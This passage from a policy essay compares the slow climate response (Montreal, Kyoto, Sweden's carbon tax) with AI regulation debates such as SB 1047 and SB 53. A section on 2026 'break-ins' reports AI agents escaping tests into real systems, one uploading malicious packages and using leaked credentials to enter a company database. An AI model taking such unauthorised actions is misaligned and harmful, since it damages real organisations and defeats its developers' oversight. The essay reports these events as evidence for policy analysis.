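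Company scientists' projections were similar to published ones, and governments had the IPCC's reports from 1990 onwards, so it is easy to overstate the importance of what companies hid. Campaigns in Washington also can't explain why China and India refused limits. But the campaigns show that some of the demand for more evidence was insincere, and that no amount of research would have satisfied the people behind it.

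### Why the ozone treaty worked

The ozone treaty succeeded despite uncertainty, possible free-riders and a hostile industry. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thinks this was mainly because the United States expected to gain far more from it than from the Kyoto Protocol. His ozone figures come from the EPA, and his Kyoto figures come from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

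| Expected effect on the United States (billion dollars) | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefits if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | About 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |

By these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on ozone controls even if no other country had acted, so it had no reason to free-ride. Most of the benefit was lives saved. The EPA projected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. The president's Council of Economic Advisers also found that controls would cost less and help more than expected, which helped settle the argument inside the Reagan administration.

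Both columns should be read with caution. A forecast of cancers to 2165 is very uncertain, and the EPA may have wanted the Montreal Protocol to look good. Kyoto's benefits look tiny partly because it was a weak treaty that lasted five years, and the model gave little weight to catastrophe. The lawyer Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis and played down other differences between the two problems. The economists Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan thought Americans were more likely to support climate action as insurance against a catastrophe. Still, Sunstein's argument is about what officials believed at the time, and the gap between the two columns is too large for moderate errors to close.

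The chemical industry was also easier to win over. A few companies made CFCs, and as Barrett notes, the same companies were best placed to make the replacements. The treaty therefore gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Coal companies have no such advantage in making solar panels.

Governments also designed the treaty well. They limited consumption of CFCs as well as production, so a country could not meet its target by importing them. From 1990, rich members paid poorer members' compliance costs, and China and India joined within two years. The threat of a trade ban was so convincing that members never had to impose one. A similar ban would be much harder to design for CO2, because almost every product takes energy to make and two identical products may have caused very different emissions.

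How soon governments acted is a less convincing explanation. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, and the climate convention came 13 years after the Charney report of 1979. After equal waits, governments agreed to binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but only to an aim for greenhouse gas emissions.

The threat of regulation helped make the ozone problem easy, though. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. Sunstein reports that new technology then made the treaty cost even less than expected. If governments had waited for cheap substitutes, they might have waited a long time.

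A later treaty provides something close to a direct test. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, with payments to poorer countries and a future ban on trade with non-members. American companies that made the next generation of coolants supported the deal, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The Senate, which would not consider Kyoto, accepted binding limits on these greenhouse gases long after 1992. The costs were low and American industry stood to gain, which suggests that these conditions mattered more than the date.

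### Could binding limits have passed in 1992?

The strongest evidence that waiting caused the weak agreements is that the European target was modest. The Bush administration itself estimated in April 1992 that existing programmes would almost meet it. Bill Clinton took office nine months later and voluntarily adopted the same goal. If Britain had not offered Bush a compromise, or if negotiations had lasted another year, a treaty with a binding target might have reached the Senate.

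A treaty with a binding target would have needed two thirds of the votes in the Senate. When the Senate approved the convention in October 1992, its foreign relations committee said that any later agreement on targets would have to come back for a separate vote. In 1993 a Congress controlled by Clinton's own party rejected his energy tax. American emissions then grew much faster than the administration had forecast, and in 2000 they were around 14 percent above the 1990 level. The officials who refused a target because the economy might grow too quickly were right about the growth. A binding limit would have forced the United States to take the expensive measures they feared or break its promise.

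Europe was not a reliable alternative. According to Barrett, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the Toronto target of a 20 percent cut by 2005, and none did. The European Community made its planned carbon tax conditional on other rich countries adopting the same one, and dropped it when they refused. The Community kept its CO2 emissions in 2000 near the 1990 level, but much of that was due to German reunification and Britain's switch from coal to gas. Its members could probably have signed and met a binding target among themselves without changing much.

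A treaty like that could have lasted as long as its targets were easy. Once they became hard, countries would probably have left, as Canada left Kyoto. Governments might have prevented exits with trade penalties, but in 1992 they would have had to threaten the United States, the world's largest economy. Barrett also warns that penalties without legitimacy may start a trade war.

Narrower agreements had a better chance. Barrett thinks the industrial gases in Kyoto, including HFCs, could have had their own treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. He cites an estimate that, by 2007, the Montreal Protocol had cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. Governments could have started on these industrial gases in the 1990s, but they did not start on HFCs until 2016. This is the clearest case in the record of a feasible step that governments took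 too late, although a separate treaty on these gases would not have reduced emissions from coal.

### Sweden's carbon tax

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in January 1991 without waiting for a treaty, a year after Finland introduced the first such tax. The rate began at 250 kronor per tonne of CO2 from fossil fuels. Later governments of both left and right kept the tax, and by 2009 the rate had passed 1,000 kronor.

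The economist Julius Andersson measured the effect of Sweden's carbon tax on transport emissions in a 2019 paper, using the synthetic control method that Almer and Winkler applied to Kyoto. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions were almost 11 percent lower in an average year than those of a weighted mix of other rich countries. Sweden had also begun to charge value-added tax on petrol and diesel, and Andersson attributed a reduction of about 6 percent to the carbon tax alone. Drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the market price, perhaps because they expected the tax to last.

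Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 without scientific certainty or other countries' consent, and the tax survived for decades. This counts against the view that free-riding makes such action impossible. But Sweden had little to lose. It produced almost no fossil fuel and got most of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear power. It also protected the industries that competed abroad. Power stations paid no carbon tax on the fuel they burned for electricity, and from 1993 manufacturers paid a quarter of the full rate. The tax fell mainly on drivers, who could not realistically go abroad for fuel. Swedish politicians evidently worried about what other countries were doing and designed the tax accordingly.

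Sweden's emissions were also only about a quarter of one percent of the world's, and a 6 percent cut in one sector made no visible difference to the climate. Its example could have mattered more if other countries had followed. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, used experiments in ten large emitters to test how the public reacts to foreign promises, and found that only unconditional pledges raised support for ambition abroad. That result suggests Sweden's approach was more persuasive than the European Community's offer to adopt a tax if everyone else did. But large emitters did not quickly copy Sweden in the 1990s.

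### How much to blame on waiting

Waiting for better science probably explains a small part of why the climate agreements were weak. It gave the White House a respectable reason to refuse targets between 1988 and 1992, and uncertainty about thresholds may have weakened every later agreement. But objections about cost and other countries' participation remained after the scientific objections had faded, and they came from interests that existed before the climate convention. Those interests caused both the delay and the weak agreements. Waiting for wider participation did more damage, since it ended only when governments gave up on binding emissions limits for any country.

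Delay also strengthened the opposition, because coal plants and the exemptions of 1992 became harder to undo over time. Nobody has measured how much easier a treaty would have been without this effect. Even if industrialised countries had cut their emissions by 30 percent, far more than any government proposed in 1992, that would have directly prevented only about a seventh of the CO2 that people have since emitted from fossil fuels and cement.

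Step 4 of the argument from delay, that earlier action was possible and would have worked better, is therefore true of some actions and doubtful for others. In the early 1990s, governments could have taxed fuel, supported early markets for solar panels and limited industrial gases, and a few did some of this. A strong worldwide treaty on CO2 probably could not have been agreed at any date, because the countries that had to sign it expected it to leave them worse off.

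## 2023 to 2026: the climate record enters the AI debate

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others cited the slow response to climate change to argue for AI rules in general. A year later, both houses of California's legislature passed a specific bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

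In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted any state law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. He thought this would burden harmless uses of large models and miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

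So Newsom still wanted rules, but better-aimed ones. However, he did not name any finding that would have changed his mind. Without such a test, a demand for evidence can go on indefinitely, as George W. Bush's questions about the climate did. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence. He added that companies building "an extremely powerful technology" now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

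### The case for evidence first

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around this time. Many came from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, though these people did not all want the same thing.

Five days before the veto, 17 academics published a fairly moderate version of the argument for waiting, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). The paper asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", a term it did not define. In the meantime it favoured more transparency, reporting of harms and possibly a registry of capable models. It also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous ability, with suitable responses. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous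 could still agree on what to do if it does. The climate convention had no such blueprint. Its members promised in 1992 to review their commitments, but they did not promise to adopt limits if scientists reported a particular finding.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter condition in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He opposed new kinds of regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He noted that many people had called GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Casado was open about his own interest. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that a venture capitalist like him should be a voice in the debate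 but "should not drive the conversation".

His example of a real marginal risk was the internet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The history of internet security also supports acting earlier than he would. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure design was too widespread to replace.

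Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticised a particular kind of evidence, the numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could justify such a number in three ways, and that none of them works here:

- Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI.
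- Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and from the frequency of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- A forecaster could point to a good track record. But someone who never gave any event less than a 1 percent chance would greatly overstate rare dangers, and by one common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to expose the error.

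The estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent.

Climate scientists in 1990 could meet this standard better than AI forecasters can, since their projections rested on known physics. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to choose, and doing nothing also relies on a guess about how large the danger is. How much the disagreement matters depends on the cost of the measure. A measure that would prevent a catastrophe, at a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, is worth adopting if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. All four figures in the last paragraph are above that. If the measure costs a twentieth as much as the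 catastrophe, the chance must be above 5 percent, and only the highest figure is. Real measures would reduce the danger without eliminating it, so the true thresholds are higher. Even so, doubts about the probabilities are a much stronger objection to banning a model than to making its developer file a report.

### Regulation that produces evidence

In early 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to these calls for evidence with *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that the available evidence is biased, partly because the companies facing regulation produce so much of it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. When Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users that year, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

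Some dangers also leave no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped persuade engineers to ignore safety warnings. Casado's point about GPT-2 has the same weakness, because the good record of earlier models is poor evidence about a model with new abilities.

To show how demands for evidence have delayed regulation before, Casper and his co-authors printed three quotations with the subjects removed and asked readers to guess their origin. One came from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, and another from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised SB 1047. The third came from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, an opponent of climate action, who called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The quotations are hard to tell apart, but honest doubters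 and paid ones often use the same words, so the resemblance does not prove anything about the motives of SB 1047's critics. Undisclosed interests are better grounds for suspicion. Five of the 17 academics who had called for a high evidentiary standard had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and their article did not disclose those ties. A note added later said that several of the academics had other affiliations, but did not name the organisations.

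The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may build, release or do with their systems, while process regulation covers how they work and what they must document or report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because doing so produces the missing evidence.

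They list 15 measures of this kind. Governments could require developers to:

- register their most capable systems, including those they use only internally;
- have independent experts assess the risks and report on them;
- document their security measures, computing power and procedures for shutting a system down;
- report serious incidents promptly.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. To reward good practice, they recommend giving courts the power to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, but no country they examined had done so.

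Without such rules, companies have a reason not to investigate their products' dangers too closely. Lawyers commonly advise them not to describe these dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If the law requires a company to write the document, it can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the paperwork would be too heavy by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take even the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for those three companies, but a weaker one for a smaller developer that has made no such promise. Another objection is that reporting would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence should influence policy.

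They also defend the cost and computing thresholds that Newsom disliked. A badly chosen threshold makes some harmless companies fill in forms if it triggers only a duty to register, while the same mistake in a ban could keep a useful product off the market.

The climate convention suggests a different worry, that governments may settle for reporting. Its members have published emissions inventories since the 1990s, but publishing them did not make countries willing to accept targets.

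### What California did next

Newsom asked three academics for advice on AI rules when he vetoed SB 1047. Their report appeared in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had led the call for a high evidentiary standard, but the authors counted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage.

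*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* includes a comparison with the energy industry. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, thought that CO2 in the air could rise by 25 percent by 2000, which might melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980, six months after an engineer told its own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt", the association published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use. The report concludes that outsiders should check what companies say about their own risks, and that independent assessments could have helped governments respond better.

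The lesson is sensible, but the climate record supports it less strongly than the report implies. The IPCC gave governments independent assessments from 1990 onwards, and they still did not agree on strong limits. Independent checks may matter more for AI, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, whereas any laboratory can measure the CO2 in the air. The report cites a 2024 index in which major developers averaged only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.

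The authors also cite the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study, as an example of acting on projections. It estimated that unchecked warming would cost at least 5 percent of world output a year, and that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent. The authors do not mention that William Nordhaus and other economists attributed much of the gap to Stern's unusually low discount rate.

They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same incentives or intentions as oil and tobacco companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans, but the authors think it is too early to know whether the companies' conduct will match.

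Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
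| Safety plan | Required, with a public version | Required, with a public version |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk was unreasonable | No limit |

Newsom accepted a computing threshold after all, once the substantive limits were gone. SB 53 regulates process almost exclusively. It resembles the Paris Agreement in one respect, because each company writes its own safety plan much as each country writes its own pledge. A country that misses its Paris pledge faces no fine, but a company that breaks its plan can be fined up to $1 million, though it can still avoid this by promising little.

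### The evidence dilemma

Newsom and Wiener disagreed over the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues explain that the dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. The 2025 edition warned that a sudden leap in ability could make a late response impossible.

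The British scholar David Collingridge described the same problem for new technologies in general in 1980, before it had its current name. As *Architecture Without an Architect?* summarises it, acting early is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with. Climate policy fits this description quite well, except that acting early was not easy.

More testing will not necessarily end the dilemma. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, pre-release tests do not always predict how a model behaves in use, developers often keep key information to themselves, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law. Process regulation can reduce the information gap, but governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a ban.

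The safety report does not recommend specific policies, so both sides can cite it. Advisers nominated by 29 countries contributed, but its authors had the final say over its content. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which lets them soften the text but makes it harder to disown later. No government has endorsed the safety report in that way.

### Institutions, disclosure and binding limits

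"Act early" can mean building institutions, requiring disclosure or setting binding limits, and a government could do any one of these without the others. Writers who compare AI directly with climate change often treat the phrase as a single piece of advice.

Creating institutions early is the easiest step to defend from the climate record, since governments created the IPCC and the climate convention before they had firm proof of human influence. For AI institutions, the main difficulty is capacity. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private labs spend in a week. Early institutions can also lock in their original rules, as the climate convention did with its consensus rule.

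Casper and colleagues mainly call for disclosure, which is also what SB 53 mainly requires. This is a modest goal by the standards of climate policy, since even the George H. W. Bush administration accepted a duty to report emissions.

In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) calls on governments to begin serious talks on enforceable AI agreements and draft the text before the risks are certain. Perlo compares the international AI summits that began in 2023 with the yearly climate conferences. At the first climate conference, in 1995, governments decided that their existing commitments were too weak, years before there was a strong scientific consensus. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a vague declaration.

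Perlo writes that many countries missed their Kyoto targets, which is wrong or at least oversimplified. Every country that stayed in the protocol complied, nine of them with the help of allowances and credits. Kyoto's larger problems were its easy targets and the absence of the United States. Perlo recognises the second problem and advises AI negotiators to find out early what their legislatures will ratify. That may be the most practical lesson in his article, although it could equally lead negotiators to ask for less.

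An article in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its dangers are also global and possibly irreversible but could arrive within years. It uses Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy, and calls on Congress to set "clear guardrails". Nordhaus's objection to Weitzman applies here too. The argument gives governments a reason to act, but doesn't show how much they should do or which guardrails would work. The article also acknowledges that many good climate policies, such as carbon prices, are still "gathering dust" at the U.S. federal level.

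The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests selling permits for frontier AI and using the revenue to help poorer economies build AI infrastructure and audit systems. Its model is the European Union's carbon market, which in 2005 capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry and let companies trade permits. The EU issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent.

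The European example shows that a weak early limit can become a strong one, though cheap renewable power and economic slumps also contributed to the fall in emissions. Companies can trade carbon permits without changing the total damage because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it. It is less clear what an AI permit would measure, since two models trained with equal computing power may carry very different risks.

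Someone who works on climate complained online that another essay of this kind drew mostly discouraging parallels and offered few lessons the AI community could act on. In reply, the essay's author suggested making safety tests a legal condition of release, penalising countries that leave any AI treaty, and campaigning through existing political networks. Only the penalty for leaving comes directly from a comparison of environmental treaties, since the ozone treaty penalised outsiders and the climate agreements did not.

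### Preparing for a crisis

Some researchers doubt that governments will agree on AI limits before something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international coordination is close to impossible at present. The United States and China both put national advantage first, and smaller powers would rather have access to the technology than restrain it. A crisis could briefly change this. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crash led to tougher rules for banks.

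They recommend preparing for a disaster rather than waiting idly for one. In their case studies of the 2008 crash, a 2017 cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments responded best when they already had institutions, experts and monitoring in place. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable uses of AI, prepare ways to shut down dangerous models and give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* also holds that major changes in world institutions require a crisis, citing the United Nations, founded after the Second World War. It treats the ozone treaty as a rare case of swift action without a crisis.

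The climate record gives less reason to expect a crisis to change policy much. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, points out that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistan floods of 2022 led to a response in proportion to the problem. The campaigner borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's explanation that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive popular movement and a set of ready ideas, all at once. In this account, AI policy already has plenty of ideas but no broad movement that could keep up the pressure after news coverage fades.

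The two views are closer than they look, because Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that such openings close quickly. Most of their examples are crises that did produce reform, which makes crises look more useful than they are on average. But a single storm is a poor comparison for an AI disaster. Climate change worsens storms rather than causing them, and the emissions behind it come from billions of people, whereas investigators might trace an AI disaster to one company and one model.

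The value of preparing also depends on the kind of crisis. A treaty drafted in advance could be very useful after a market crash or a large cyberattack, when governments could still put it into force, but it would be of little use after a permanent loss of control over an AI system.

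## How far AI resembles climate change

Step 5 of the argument from delay holds that AI is like climate change in the respects that matter. Some differences between the two make early action on AI more urgent, others make early action more likely to go wrong, and a few do both. Much also depends on whether early action means building institutions, requiring disclosure or setting limits.

### Steady harm and sudden harm

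Every tonne of CO2 adds about the same amount of warming, so each year of delay does a roughly predictable amount of damage. Some AI harms could build up in a similar way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative risks. Loss of control is more likely to involve a threshold, with little visible harm until a model can evade its developer's controls.

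Nobody knows where that threshold is, and new abilities can appear abruptly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that developers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they scale up training, but not which abilities it will gain. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models lists the possibility of sudden changes as models scale up among the limitations of its analysis.

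Waiting a year could be disastrous if the threshold is close, but would do almost no harm if it is far away. Governments can't tell how close it is, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for acting before any harm is visible. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with hidden thresholds suggest that it also makes an international agreement harder to reach.

### Speed

According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power that developers use to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, governments that waited three years would face models trained with 64 to 125 times as much computing power. By contrast, annual global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement took 34 years, from 1990 to 2024, to grow by 70 percent.

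Fast progress strengthens the case for building institutions early, because governments need years to hire experts and pass laws. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments that start only once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. But detailed limits are harder to justify when progress is fast, because a rule that takes two years to negotiate may describe models that developers have already replaced.

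### What governments can undo

People cannot yet remove CO2 from the air on a large scale. A developer can quickly withdraw a dangerous AI model if it keeps the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training and needs to run) on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model, and no government can collect all the copies. In this respect publishing weights is like emitting CO2, so the case for acting early is stronger for the decision to publish a very capable model's weights than for a model that its developer can still withdraw. Publication also has real benefits, since it lets outside researchers study the model and reduces the control that a few companies have over the technology.

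AI can also become locked in through use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, worries that companies and scientists concentrate on the few AI designs that score best on current tests, so when one turns out to be harmful, safer alternatives may be too far behind to replace it. The nuclear industry had this problem after military needs shaped the choice of reactors. Gans suggests funding research on neglected designs now, much as early support for solar panels gave governments an alternative to coal.

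Equipment should be less of an obstacle for AI policy than it was for climate policy, because AI chips become outdated within several years, while a coal plant can run for 40. Lock-in is therefore a reason to act early on AI mainly where people come to depend on a system or where its weights are public.

### Fewer parties and less visible work

Only a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop frontier AI, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels and 195 countries take part in the climate talks. If each of ten parties had a 1 percent chance of objecting to an agreement, the chance that none would object would be about 90 percent, compared with 14 percent for 195 parties. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from the small number of CFC producers. Having so few AI developers strengthens the case for seeking an agreement early, before more companies and countries can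 build frontier AI.

However, AI development is much harder to observe than emissions. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave extensive private data to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, so METR could judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them. This is a good argument for early disclosure rules, because without them outsiders could not tell whether a company was obeying a later limit.

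### The cost of restraint

Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to yearly economic growth in the United States until 2040. With baseline growth of 2 percent a year, a ten-year halt to adoption would leave the economy about 6 percent smaller than it could have been if AI's contribution is 0.6 points a year, and about 16 percent smaller if it is 1.8. In the early 1990s, the Congressional Budget Office thought a gradual carbon tax would reduce output by 1 to 2 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because a total halt is far more drastic than a gradual tax, but they show why strict limits on AI need a stronger justification. They are a weak argument against reporting rules, which cost far less.

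Military and commercial rivalry is the main limit to the comparison in Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. Many Americans fear that rules at home would help Chinese firms, and some people think limits on AI in warfare would favour an adversary. China and the United States also compete to write the international rules. A country that gives up coal may lose some industry to its neighbours, but it does not expect them to gain a decisive military advantage. Governments mostly failed to agree on early binding limits on CO2, and rivalry makes such limits even harder to agree on for AI.

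### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents across 141,006 test runs in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

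The Claude models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test gave it to them. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public site where most Python programmers get their packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the same model internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

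Anthropic first thought its models had simply mistaken the real internet for a simulation, but it retracted that explanation in September. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous. They found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

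On 29 September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Compared with earlier cases, the interval was very short:

| Evidence | Next agreement | Interval | Binding limits |
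|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | Yes |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | Climate convention, May 1992 | About 2 years | No |
| IPCC finds a human influence on climate, 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | About 2 years | Yes, for industrialised countries |
| AI break-ins disclosed, from July 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | About 2 months | No |

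The short interval between the break-ins and the accord does not show that one caused the other, just as the IPCC's 1995 finding did not start the Kyoto talks, which were already under way. AI companies had made voluntary safety promises before. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the incidents coincided with an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Either the incidents or the acceleration could have influenced the companies and the White House. The accord was also easier to reach than a treaty, because it took only one government and a few firms. It contains less than even the climate convention, which created a legal duty to report.

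The companies' response is better evidence that they can act quickly. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which loses them time against competitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared a month after the company's first disclosure. These events count against the idea that evidence on AI will take decades to arrive. But other dangers may not leave victims and computer records as break-ins do.

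Even these break-ins took time to find. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' actions and found no others as serious. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

METR found a similar weakness in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's judgement that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.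 Anthropic had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Climate scientists in 1990 were not certain what was warming the planet, but they could measure the warming. If AI developers might miss a rise in risk altogether, a government that waits for a clear signal could wait too long. That possibility strengthens the case for acting early, especially by funding better tests.

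### Disagreement among experts

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge that scientists have no consensus on whether AI threatens human survival. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and AI, over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to act despite the lack of consensus. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and appears in Article 3(3) of the climate convention.

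That article did not make governments cut emissions, so the same principle seems unlikely to have more effect on AI. Another problem, according to Winter and Bullock, is that the precautionary principle offers little guidance on what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risk. A government that accepts it still has to decide, for example, whether to restrict the size of models or what people use them for.

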